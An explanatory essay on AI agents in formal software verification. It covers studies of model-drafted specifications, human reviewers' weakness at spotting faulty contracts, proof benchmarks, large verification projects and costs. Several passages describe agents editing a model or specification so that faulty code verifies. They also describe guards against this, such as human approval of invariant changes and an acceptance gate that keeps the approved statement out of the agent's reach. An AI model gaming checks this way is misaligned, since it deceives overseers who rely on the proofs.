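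A specification goes stale most easily when nothing connects it to the code. *Two attempts to compare a TLA+ spec with a C++ implementation*, by a MongoDB engineer, raises the concern that the two would drift apart as both changed. CCF's team found that its model and code had already drifted apart, because different people maintained them and understood the protocol differently. ShardStore's team first wrote its models in specialised languages, then rewrote them in Rust, the language ShardStore itself is written in. Its developers also use the models in place of real components in unit tests, so an out-of-date model tends to break the build.

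An agent can still add a feature unnoticed if the model does not include it and the tests never use it, because every comparison will continue to pass. After missing the cache bug, ShardStore's team began to measure which code its random tests reach. Running the same check on agents' changes takes little effort, and a person can then decide whether an untested feature belongs in the model.

When a comparison fails, an agent can make it pass by changing either the code or the model. Changing the model may be right, and CCF's engineers made 107 changes to theirs while introducing trace checking. For the rejected updates, this was safe because the engineers left the safety properties unchanged and checked them again afterwards. A team could likewise let agents update the steps of a model but require a person to approve any change to its invariants or to the limits of the search. A reference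 model like ShardStore's needs stricter control because it defines the right answers. ShardStore's is 450 lines, short enough for a person to read every change.

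## Checking that a specification says what people meant

Having a person approve each change to a specification helps only if that person notices when a change is wrong. On line 14, engineers wrote the formal model, and other engineers compared it with the requirements by hand. With coding agents, a language model often drafts the formal specification, and the person who approves it may never have written one.

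### How faithfully models draft specifications

Models can now usually write specifications that pass a type check. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write Lean specifications for 350 programming tasks from two collections. On the 189 tasks in one collection, 85–96% of attempts passed Lean's type check, depending on the prompts and tools around the model. A type check catches errors such as a misspelt name or a number used in place of a list, but it cannot show that the specification describes the right task.

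The researchers also wrote a specification to show how misleading a good test score can be. Its postcondition accepted every right output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the function had to handle. Any program satisfies such a specification, because the postcondition applies only when the precondition is true. The example shows that a useless specification can score well, but it doesn't show that models often write one.

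*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the content of specifications as well as their form. Six models each had to write Rocq specifications for 164 small tasks, given correct Python programs. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted every example of correct behaviour, but could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong outputs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 28% passing, followed by GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus at about 15%. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 1%.

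These scores understate the quality of the drafts. The researchers also wrote and reviewed their own specifications for all 164 tasks, and only 30% of those passed the first half of the test, because the model that searched for proofs often failed to find one. Gemini's 28% is therefore close to what experts would have scored. For the weaker models, the main obstacle was writing valid Rocq.

### Specifications that copy a bug

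In both studies the model had no faulty code to copy from, but existing code often has bugs, and an agent that writes a specification for it can copy them. Suppose a shop ships orders of 100 euros or more for free, but its program checks whether the total is *greater than* 100. A model that reads both the rule and the program may write the postcondition "shipping is free exactly when the total is greater than 100". The verifier then proves that the program meets this postcondition, even though the program wrongly charges for shipping on orders of exactly 100 euros.

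Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested for this with 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models received each program with its task description, but no hint that the program was wrong, and wrote contracts in ACSL, a specification language for C. A faithful contract should make verification fail here. The researchers used test cases to sort the drafts:

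| Draft specification | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, so verification failed as it should | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Matched the faulty code, which passed | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too weak, so the faulty code passed | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Wrong in another way, verification failed | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Could not be sorted | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |

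Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the programs. The verifier accepted faulty code in 185 of the 2,709 attempts (7%), and in 111 of those the specification repeated the code's mistake. GPT-5.5 had the fewest of these failures, 33, but in 27 of them the specification repeated the mistake. Such specifications are harder to spot than weak ones because they can look complete and precise.

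The true share of faithful drafts is probably higher, at least for GPT-5.5. In a sample of 50 of its drafts, people judged 15 faithful, while the automatic sorting classified only seven that way. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning, and such reasoning consistently improved specifications from open models in *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). But contest tasks come with clearer descriptions than most industrial software.

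Feedback from the verifier can make a specification better or worse. When a proof fails, the code and the specification disagree, and the model has to decide which is wrong. Wang and colleagues built a workflow that let models revise their draft specifications over several rounds. It raised the share of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29% overall, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse. An agent told to keep going until the proof succeeds has even more reason to change the specification to match faulty code.

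The obvious remedy is to write the specification before the code exists. However, specifications written without sight of the code verified only 9% of *correct* programs, compared with 23% for those written from the code alone. A model needs the code largely to write loop invariants and other help for the prover, so a team could fix the contract (the precondition and postcondition) first and let the agent add the invariants later. Wang and colleagues tested a similar approach, in which the model first worked out the contract from the requirement alone. It made almost no difference, but the model could still change the contract after seeing the code.

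For now, a drafted specification is also a poor way to detect bugs on its own. In a test on 557 of the programs, GPT-5.5 reasoning about the code in plain language recognised 88% of the correct programs and passed 6% of the faulty ones. When it used specifications and a verifier, it recognised at most a third of the correct programs.

### How well people read temporal logic

Bad draft specifications would matter less if readers caught them. Much of the evidence on whether they do concerns temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic and is common in specifications of long-running systems.

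*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people misunderstand linear temporal logic, after a roboticist explained it wrongly in a research talk and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The study tested 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who already knew the logic, and a later group of 11 students who explained their thinking aloud. The three groups got 23%, 15% and 24% of their answers wrong when translating formulas into English, and 47%, 28% and 47% wrong when translating English into formulas.

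People often misread formulas like "Red until Green", which described a panel of coloured lights. This formula means that red stays on until green comes on, and that green must eventually come on. Half of the first student group and nine of the 11 later students thought that green might never come on. When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". Without it, "if the alarm sounds, the door is locked" applies only to the first moment.

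People read formulas more reliably than they write them, so it makes some sense to have a model write them and a person check them. But the reviewer must also judge whether a formula guarantees what people want, which is much harder than translating it.

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can tell what a specification allows. Its 62 participants, 13 of whom knew formal methods well, saw positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a specification that limited the blue team's plans. They had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win (making it "valid"), whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet it. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

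Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were mostly right about valid ones and mostly wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many stopped checking after finding one winning plan. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher but were just as confident when wrong. Participants preferred a version in indented English to the raw formulas but did no better with it.

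Most of these people were new to the logic and had little at stake, so the 45% figure is weak evidence about professional reviewers. Their tendency to approve deserves more attention, because Siu and colleagues also found signs of it in the data from Greenman's study, and a more recent experiment found it among programmers.

### How well programmers judge AI-written contracts

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each saw ten short functions with a description and a postcondition written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and judged whether the postcondition was correct. They recognised 74% of correct postconditions but only 49% of incorrect ones. Their confidence was about four out of five in both cases, and experience made no measurable difference.

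The most deceptive example was a postcondition for a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. For [1,1,2] and [1,4], the right answer is [1]. The postcondition rejected this answer because it kept the repeats from the first list and compared the answer with [1,1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw the postcondition noticed the fault.

Ratings are even less informative than these judgements. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students with training in ACSL rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Kaufman's results suggest that people would also rate many wrong specifications highly.

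The programmers who caught a faulty postcondition took about 123 seconds on average, against 97 for those who let one through. Ten other programmers thought aloud while they worked, and when they relied on intuition they were wrong in seven of 12 cases. The easier postconditions were usually those they could compare with the description clause by clause. A team can help reviewers by asking for one clause per sentence of the requirement and by allowing more time than a quick approval takes.

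### Right and wrong examples

Every faulty postcondition in Kaufman's experiment rejected at least one correct output. People can find such a fault without reading the formula by running the postcondition on inputs whose correct outputs they have agreed on, such as the two lists above. The examples must include an input that exposes the fault, though, and lists without repeats would not have exposed this one.

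Right answers cannot show that a specification is too weak. Lahiri discusses a Dafny specification for shared elements that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". Apart from a clause that forbids repeats, it amounted to this, where `r` is the result:

```
ensures forall x :: x in r ==> (x in a && x in b)
```

A specification for finding the elements two lists share is too weak if it says only that everything in the result must be in both lists. For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], it accepts the correct result [2,3], but also [2] and the empty list. It must also require that every element in both lists be in the result, which calls for a two-way implication (`<==>`), as with PDD Kit's login rule. An automatic check found this weakness by changing the outputs of known examples and testing whether the specification still accepted them. Across the whole set of specifications, the check found five mistakes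 that the human reviewers had missed.

Wrong outputs used to test a specification must be plausible. In Yang's study, every draft that passed on all the correct examples also passed the test with wrong outputs, so that test removed no drafts. The researchers think their correct examples, more than 700 per task, had already filtered out the weak drafts, and that such simple tasks leave little room for weak specifications. The ten wrong outputs per task may also have been too easy to reject.

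Examples should also cover the precondition. A short list of inputs that the function must accept would have exposed the unusable contract that Nair and colleagues built. But if one model writes both the examples and the specification, both can reflect the same misreading, so a person should confirm at least the expected answers.

### Deliberate faults in the code

Mutation testing is another way to find weak specifications. It involves making small changes to a working program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checking whether the specification rejects each altered version. Brooker did something similar by hand with the lock client.

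*Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether assertions that models had placed inside correct programs held when the program ran correctly and rejected altered versions. Assertions from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an older open model, scored 0.63 out of 1 on the first test but only 0.26 on the second. A typical useless assertion is that a list's length is at least zero, which is always true. Training on this kind of feedback more than quadrupled the rejection score in the best case, though from a low starting point.

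Reviewers can easily understand a surviving fault, which is a fault the specification fails to rule out. For example, "Your specification would also allow a program that drops the last customer" is a much clearer warning than a missing arrow in a formula.

Mutation testing assumes that the original program is correct. In the shop example, the postcondition copied from the faulty code would reject a version that ships free above 90 euros, so it would score well even though the mistake at exactly 100 euros remained. Mutation testing also cannot find a rule that is missing from both the code and the specification, such as one that limits free shipping to domestic orders.

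### Watching a model run

Animation lets people watch a model's behaviour without reading formulas, and it has exposed errors even in fully proved models. If Siu's participants did stop at the first winning plan, it would have been most useful to show them a losing plan that the specification still allowed. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs beside the specification. Greenman and colleagues think some of their students' errors would have disappeared if the questions had asked for one run that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, but neither group tested its idea.

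For "Red until Green", the run worth showing is one where red stays on forever, because the formula forbids it and a reader may think otherwise. Animation works less well for finding omissions. If a railway model leaves out one type of signal, no run will include that signal, so viewers will notice the omission only if they remember that the signal exists.

### Translating the specification back into plain language

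A second model can translate the formal specification back into English, and a person or a third model can compare the result with the original request. The translator should not see the request, or it may repeat what the specification was supposed to say. For the weak contract above, a faithful translation would be "every element of the result is in both lists, and nothing appears twice". Someone comparing this with the original request, "return all shared elements", has a fair chance of noticing that the specification doesn't require the result to include all of them.

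The evidence on whether explaining a specification in English helps human readers is discouraging. Siu's English version brought no improvement. In Kaufman's experiment, AI-written explanations of postconditions, which the researchers had checked for accuracy, did not significantly improve programmers' judgements. When explanations left something out, programmers were less accurate than with exact explanations and more confident than with no explanation.

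Neither experiment tested having a separate model do the comparison, which might work better because a model doesn't get tired. Until someone measures that, back-translation is best used to flag possible errors in a specification, and a matching translation is not a good reason to approve one.

### Asking the person

TiCoder, a research system that Lahiri describes, checks what users meant by showing them concrete cases. It generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs that produce different outputs. For "find the shared elements from two lists", it might show the user the inputs [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] with the output [2,2]. If the user rejects that output, TiCoder discards the candidates that keep repeats and saves the answer as a test for later versions.

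In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, and they found the work less demanding. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and the developers judged code, not formal specifications. Still, this is the largest improvement in human judgement in any of these experiments. A plausible reason is that people are much better at saying what should happen in one case than at seeing everything a formula allows.

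The questions depend on disagreement between candidates. If every candidate applies the 100-euro limit before subtracting a discount, TiCoder generates no question about it, even if the shop meant the limit to apply to the discounted price. Kiro's comparison of several logical translations has the same limitation. Drawing candidates from different models should help, unless all the candidates contain the same assumption.

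Questions and agreed examples have an advantage over the other aids because they add information about what people want. Mutation testing, animation and back-translation only show what the specification already permits, and someone still has to recognise when that is wrong.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

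This was possible so quickly because the statement is tiny. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It says that apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the function has real part ½. Slightly rearranged, the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, is one line:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
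```

Here ℂ stands for the complex numbers and `s.re` for the real part of *s*. The condition `s ≠ 1` excludes the one point where the zeta function is undefined.

The line is correct only if the definition of `riemannZeta` is correct. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that added this theory and the statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The paper was published 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make the proof easier. The project also proved a classical theorem about prime numbers, which would have been difficult with badly wrong definitions. Experts in Lean and number theory had also examined the statement.

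The communities then made sure that Alpöge's library proved exactly this statement. They put the statement in a separate file that used only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the library was identical to it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) explains why the five main theorems mean what they should and checks that they rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

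Miranda argued in April that checking a translation into Lean is "dramatically cheaper than checking a proof". The Riemann hypothesis supports this claim, but it is about as favourable a case as one could find, because mathematicians had studied the statement for more than 160 years and agreed on what it meant.

### Why business software rarely has such a statement

Nobody has settled what "Orders of 100 euros or more ship free" means, although it looks just as simple. Does the limit apply before or after a discount? Do gift cards count? If the customer returns half the order, does the shop charge for shipping afterwards? The marketing and finance departments may disagree, and some of these questions may not occur to anyone until a customer complains. The shop may also change the limit, for example to 80 euros next month.

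The definitions are also less reliable. Thousands of people use Mathlib's definitions and would run into many of the mistakes, while "order total" may mean one thing in the shop's checkout and another in its accounts. And there are far more rules. The Roissy shuttle's model was already long, even though its software had one well-understood job.

A mathematician wants a proof only to show that the statement is true, but users of an online shop care about its speed, its error messages and what it does with their address, whether or not the specification mentions them.

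Some rules in business software come close to the mathematical case. Cedar's rule that "forbid" always overrides "permit" is short and stable, and everyone who writes access rules has a reason to understand it. A team could pick a few rules like this, write them down before the agent starts, and test them with examples that people have agreed on. It could also reuse the last step of the Riemann check by having the acceptance gate keep its own copy of the approved statement, out of the agent's reach, and compare it with what the agent proved.

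## What agents can prove and what the process costs

If an acceptance gate checks a proof against its own copy of the approved statement, nobody needs to know how the agent found the proof. At least for small programs, proving has become one of the easiest parts of the workflow for agents. Most of the remaining work is deciding what to prove and checking that the formal statement captures it.

### How an agent works with a verifier

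An agent writes code and a proof, runs the verifier, reads the errors and revises its work until the verifier accepts it. One example comes from VeriContest, a benchmark of about 1,000 programming-competition problems in Rust. The task is to reverse the digits of a whole number, so that 123 becomes 321. Inputs and outputs are 32-bit numbers, which range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, and the function must return 0 if the reversed number does not fit. The program drops the sign, moves the digits across one at a time and then restores the sign. Its loop looks roughly like this:

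```
left = |x|;  out = 0
while left > 0:
    next = 10*out + (left mod 10)
    if next > 2147483647: return 0
    out  = next
    left = left div 10
```

Suppose an agent's first version doesn't account for the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, which has no positive 32-bit counterpart. The verifier then reports that it cannot prove |*x*| is at most 2,147,483,647 for every allowed *x*. The bound fails for only one of about 4.3 billion inputs, so random tests would almost certainly miss it. The agent can work out the exception from the error and add a line that returns 0 for it, which is correct because the reversed number, 8,463,847,412, doesn't fit in 32 bits either.

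The agent must then find an invariant for the loop. The specification defines the expected answer with a recursive function, which ignores the size limit in this simplified form:

```
rev(left, out) = out                                        if left = 0
rev(left, out) = rev(left div 10, 10*out + (left mod 10))   otherwise
```

A suitable invariant is that `rev(left, out)` equals `rev(|x|, 0)`. For 123, the pairs `(left, out)` are (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321), and `rev` gives 321 for each of them. Every pass of the loop replaces the current pair with the arguments of the recursive call, so the value of `rev` cannot change. When `left` reaches 0, `rev(left, out)` equals `out`, so `out` is the expected answer.

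*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 found essentially this invariant on its own and proved the theorem in about two minutes with about 150 lines of Lean. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which makes the verifier, Rust-Prover. It translates Rust programs and their specifications into Lean.

In their experiment, the agent could edit only the proof, not the code. It could run Lean on scratch copies as often as it liked, but had at most 40 official checks per theorem. Each check required the theorem to match the original exactly and allowed only Lean's three standard axioms. The researchers then rechecked every accepted proof in a clean copy of the project. The agent could also hand back a theorem it thought was false, with its reasons.

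The chance to revise makes a large difference. In a separate test, Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the 50 VeriContest problems with the longest reference proofs and had it write Verus proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some in training. The Lean proofs are better evidence of ability, because nobody had published Lean proofs for these problems.

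### Proofs of a given specification

In 2025, models were poor at writing proofs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 189 small Lean tasks, scoring the code, the specification and the proof separately. The best general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of tasks but found only 4.9% of the proofs in one try. Even 64 rounds of revision with Lean's error messages raised the proof rate to at most 20.1%. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer found that the coding agent Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a human "project manager" for the whole job.

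Agents have since improved a lot. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports new results on VERINA and on CLEVER, a set of 161 tasks that also uses Lean. In a harder version of the VERINA task, the agent receives only the specification and must write both the program and its proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives an early result for this version, and *P³* (2026) gives a later one. The early VeriContest score comes from the benchmark's paper, *VeriContest* (2026).

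| Benchmark | What the agent received | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Specification and code | 4.9% (one try) | 87% (159 of 183) |
| VERINA | Specification | 25.4% (nine models combined) | 72% |
| VeriContest | Specification and code | 13.8% (one try) | 100% (1,325 theorems) |
| CLEVER | Specification | 9% (14 of 161) | 92% (72 of 78) |

The later models were better, but most of them could also revise their proofs using the verifier's errors, and two of the later results leave out tasks that turned out to be faulty. A comparison by Serbanuta and colleagues isolates the effect of better models. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, proved none of ten sample theorems in 43 attempts. Haiku 5.5, with the same tools and limits, proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest, where it proved eight.

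These tasks are short, self-contained programs, whereas real software has many files that depend on one another. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) tested agents on proofs from larger Lean projects. Claude Code with Opus 5 solved all 100 tasks in a subset of the benchmark VeriSoftBench, but only 89 under stricter rules about which axioms a proof may use. The researchers did not run the other 400 tasks, so the success rate on the full benchmark could be lower.

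A proof also doesn't cover qualities that the specification omits. *P³* warns that VERINA's specifications put no limit on running time, so an agent can satisfy them with a program that takes exponential time. Such a program might give the right answer for ten items but take too long to be useful for a hundred.

### When the agent also writes the specification

The results are harder to interpret when an agent receives only an English description and must also write the specification. The best model in the original VeriContest paper completed the whole task for 6.8% of problems. It got 57% of specifications and 14% of proofs right, with one attempt at each. Serbanuta and colleagues overcame the difficulty with proofs but did not repeat the specification task.

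CLEVER scores specifications strictly. The agent must prove that its specification is equivalent to one a person wrote, and that its program meets the human-written one. In the original evaluation, models did both for only one of the 161 tasks. Sosso and colleagues later tested three newer agents, and the best of them succeeded on 59.

Many of the failures came from errors in the benchmark. The researchers found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 15 tasks, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". For example, "if the list is not empty, the result is its largest number" would become "the list is not empty *and* the result is its largest number", which no program can satisfy for an empty list.

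With both kinds of error removed, the best agent succeeded from start to finish on 151 of 157 tasks (96%). But the agents themselves judged whether a specification was a valid reading of the description, although the researchers inspected the best agent's work. Some valid specifications differed from the human ones, most often in how the program should handle inputs at the edge of the permitted range, such as an empty list.

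A proof attempt sometimes exposes a bad specification, but not reliably. Claude reported a flaw in 44 of the 81 tasks with a faulty specification or supporting definition, yet it proved a program correct in 34 others. It was much more likely to find a proof when the flaw made the specification too weak (13 of 17 tasks) than when it did not (21 of 64). This is as expected, because a missing requirement makes a proof easier, while a contradictory one makes it impossible. Teams can therefore treat an agent's failure to find a proof as a useful warning about the specification, but they should not assume that a successful proof means the specification is right.

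### 239 entry points in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published the largest project of this kind so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. All of the libraries take part in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding it random and deliberately malformed inputs to make it crash.

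A fuzz test has an entry point, a small piece of code that passes each input to the library. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so nobody had to describe what each library does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude then proved that the program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, no failed assertion and no memory-safety error, such as reading past the end of a list. The number of possible inputs of this size has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could try only a tiny fraction of them.

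The proofs are about the compiled instructions, so they do not depend on a correct compiler. They do depend on a model of the computer, which includes a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and the relevant behaviour of Linux. Each program is a single file that contains all the library code it needs and runs one task at a time. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs do not cover several tasks running at once, libraries loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware.

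The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq. For an entry point in cJSON, a library that reads the JSON data format, 391 lines of C required about 630,000 lines of proof. This is far more than in projects where people wrote the proofs:

| Verified program | Size | Lines of proof | Proof lines per unit of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar model | 1,673 lines of Lean | 5,714 | 3 per line |
| AWS authorization engine | 2,751 lines of Dafny | 11,570, including the specification | 4 per line |
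| seL4 kernel | 8,700 lines of C | about 165,000 | 19 per line |
| cJSON entry point | 391 lines of C | about 630,000 | 1,600 per line |

Part of the difference comes from working with compiled code, since one line of C can become many instructions and the program file also contains supporting code. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The rest of the difference arises because Claude had little reason to keep its proofs short. When people wrote proofs, length was a rough guide to the work involved, but now it mostly affects how long the proof checker runs.

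Anthropic said the work took a few weeks. EconoTimes and OpenNET give no figure for its cost. The seL4 work took twenty person-years, but comparing the two figures would overstate the saving because the projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes. A JSON reader that rejected every file would still satisfy the no-crash property.

The property is still worth having, because attackers commonly use memory errors to take over programs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude did not prove every target. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of the unfinished ones, along with the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, and has invited outsiders to check the results.

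The same project included two proofs of stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language and used Verus to prove that it matches a formal description of Python. To check that description, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard Python interpreter. The results agreed for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining 850 or so involved known edge cases.

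### Cost by stage

Even before agents, proof was a modest share of the work in some projects. Engineers used the B method to develop signalling software for the Canarsie line of the New York subway. Formalising the requirements took 28 person-months, while refinement, proof and functional testing took nine each.

| Stage | Person-months on the Canarsie line | What agents can do now |
|---|---|---|
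| Formalising the requirements | 28 | Draft a formal version, which people must compare with what they meant |
| Refinement into code | 9 | Write small programs that meet a given specification |
| Proof | 9 | Write nearly all proofs in current benchmarks |
| Functional testing | 9 | Write and run tests, with expected results taken from the requirements |

The total is 55 person-months. If agents had done all the refinement and proof, people would still have had 37 person-months of work, a third less. If agents had also done the testing, the 28 person-months of formalising would have remained, so the project would have gone only about twice as fast. Lecomte and colleagues concluded that a voluntary method needs roughly a tenfold speedup before industry adopts it. To reach that, agents would also have to cut the work of formalising by at least four-fifths.

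Agents can probably cut some of those 28 months, since part of the time went into writing formal text, which agents do quickly. Another part presumably went into finding gaps in the requirements and asking people what they wanted. The figures do not separate the two, and they come from a single railway project. The saving may be quite different for a web service, where the requirements are looser and people may disagree more about them.

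Serbanuta and colleagues report the clearest costs for the proof stage. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 VeriContest theorems in about 35 hours, with three agents working at once, for $1,792. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the most expensive cost $5.67. The hardest class of problems cost about three times as much as the easiest.

Cheaper models can do most of this work. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna tried each theorem first, and Opus took over only when Luna failed. Luna proved 1,146 theorems and Opus the other 179, for a total of at least $643. This was cheaper but slower, with a median of 32 minutes per proof. At the first run's average of $1.35, the 2,250 or so proofs that engineers on line 14 had to guide by hand would cost about $3,000. Those proofs may have been harder or easier than competition problems, but even at ten times that price they would be a small part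 of a metro line's budget.

These prices cover only the use of the models, not the work of the engineers who built Rust-Prover or the experts who wrote and reviewed the original specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues also had to restate every specification for their own tool. A conventional program translated 768 of them and agents translated 239. Test suites could fully check 658 of the translations. For most of the others, agents reviewed the translation or a sample from its group against the original. The researchers say they do not yet know how well their results carry over to customers' software, for which someone has to write the specification from scratch.

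Human attention is now expensive compared with proof. In Kaufman's experiment, programmers who caught a faulty postcondition took about two minutes, which at an assumed $60 an hour costs $2, more than the median proof. A person reading once missed about half of the faulty postconditions, so a careful team would pay for several readings or for agreed examples as well. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, from the verification company Runtime Verification, likewise write that "the bottleneck has moved to specification, modeling," and the choice of assumptions. Their company sells help with these tasks, but the prices above support their claim.

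### Can a specification be longer than the program?

Engineers have long considered formal verification useful only in niche cases, if at all. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits the arguments against it now that AI has revived interest. One objection matters particularly for people who hope to read a specification instead of code. A specification that describes everything a program must do may be as long as the program and harder to understand.

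The digit-reversing function is a good example. Its specification defines the right answer by taking digits off one end of a number and adding them to the other, just as the program does, so a reader has to follow nearly the same calculation and saves little effort. The specification uses numbers of unlimited size, so the reader can ignore the 32-bit arithmetic where the bug was, but that is a small gain for a function of a dozen lines.

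In VERINA, the median program has nine lines and the median specification has four, but the longest program has 38 lines and the longest specification has 62. A short program can call powerful library functions, and its specification may need many lines to state what these functions achieve together.

Larger systems tend to have shorter specifications relative to their code, because much of that code exists to make them fast or to handle storage. ShardStore's reference models are 1% as long as the code they describe, Cedar's Lean model is 11% as long, and the Roissy shuttle's abstract model is 25% as long.

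These figures weaken the objection about length, although the teams chose systems they expected to suit the method. The models also leave things out. ShardStore's, for example, do not describe how long an operation takes. A specification that covered speed, error messages, logging and every screen a user sees would be much longer, and nobody in these projects tried to write one.

The objection about difficulty is harder to answer. CLEVER's tasks are small, and people wrote its specifications carefully for publication, yet half contained an error. Many of these errors were mistakes in using the formal language, such as writing "and" instead of "if … then". Agents made few such mistakes, and most errors in their specifications were missing requirements. It would therefore be sensible for the agent to write the formal text and for a person to look for missing requirements, using the examples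 and questions described in the previous section.

Teams can also avoid writing a full specification by proving a partial property that is simple to state. The same one-sentence no-crash property worked for 239 entry points in libraries that do completely different things. Similarly, a team can state that "no customer can read another customer's messages" without describing everything else a messaging service does. The rest of the service then needs another kind of check, and the team should record which parts have only been tested.

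Teams can also base a specification on something that already exists. The Anthropic project took its specifications from fuzz tests, and the AWS authorization engine had an old version to match. Tolmach and Klaus add that a formal model is useful even if nobody proves that the program conforms to it. A team can compare the program with the model on random inputs, rerun the comparison after each change, or generate new code from the model. This spreads the work of writing and checking the model over several uses.

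A team can write full specifications only for the parts where a mistake would do serious harm, as AWS does for access rules. Cheap proofs make it reasonable to specify more of the program than before. The limit is now how many contracts people can read properly, and a team with two competent reviewers may reach that limit long before it runs out of money for proofs.

### Changing a specification

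The length of a change to a requirement is a poor guide to how much work it will take. Suppose a team has a verified program that sorts customer records by surname, using the selection sort from the first section. Someone then asks that customers with the same surname stay in their original order, which adds one clause to the contract.

The existing program does not satisfy the new clause. If the records are in the order Smith (Anna), Smith (Ben), Jones, the first pass of selection sort swaps Jones with Anna Smith, which puts Ben Smith ahead of Anna. The agent has to use a different algorithm, find a new invariant and write a new proof. For a program this small, that might cost a few dollars. A person still has to read the new clause and confirm that it describes what the team wants, for instance that "original order" means the order in the input file and not the order in which the customers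 registered.

Contracts also make it possible to see where a change affects other parts of a program. If a function guarantees more than before, its own proof may fail, but its callers can still rely on everything it guaranteed earlier. If it guarantees less, its own proof still holds, but its callers' proofs may fail. A stricter precondition on the input can also break the callers' proofs, while a looser one can break the function's own. The verifier finds every proof that no longer works. Without contracts, somebody has to remember which code depends on the old behaviour.

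Proofs can also fail for reasons unrelated to requirements, as AWS found while building its authorization engine. Fedorin lists proof repair among the topics designers of a mainstream verifiable language need to consider. Agents that prove most theorems in minutes should make repairs faster, though nobody has measured this on a large program over several years.

Proofs about compiled code have the same problem, but to a greater degree. Updating a library, or even building the same version with another compiler, changes the instructions, so the old proof no longer applies as it stands. When a library in the Anthropic project gets a security fix, an agent will have to prove the new version, perhaps reusing parts of the old proof. The no-crash property will stay the same, so nobody will need to approve it again.

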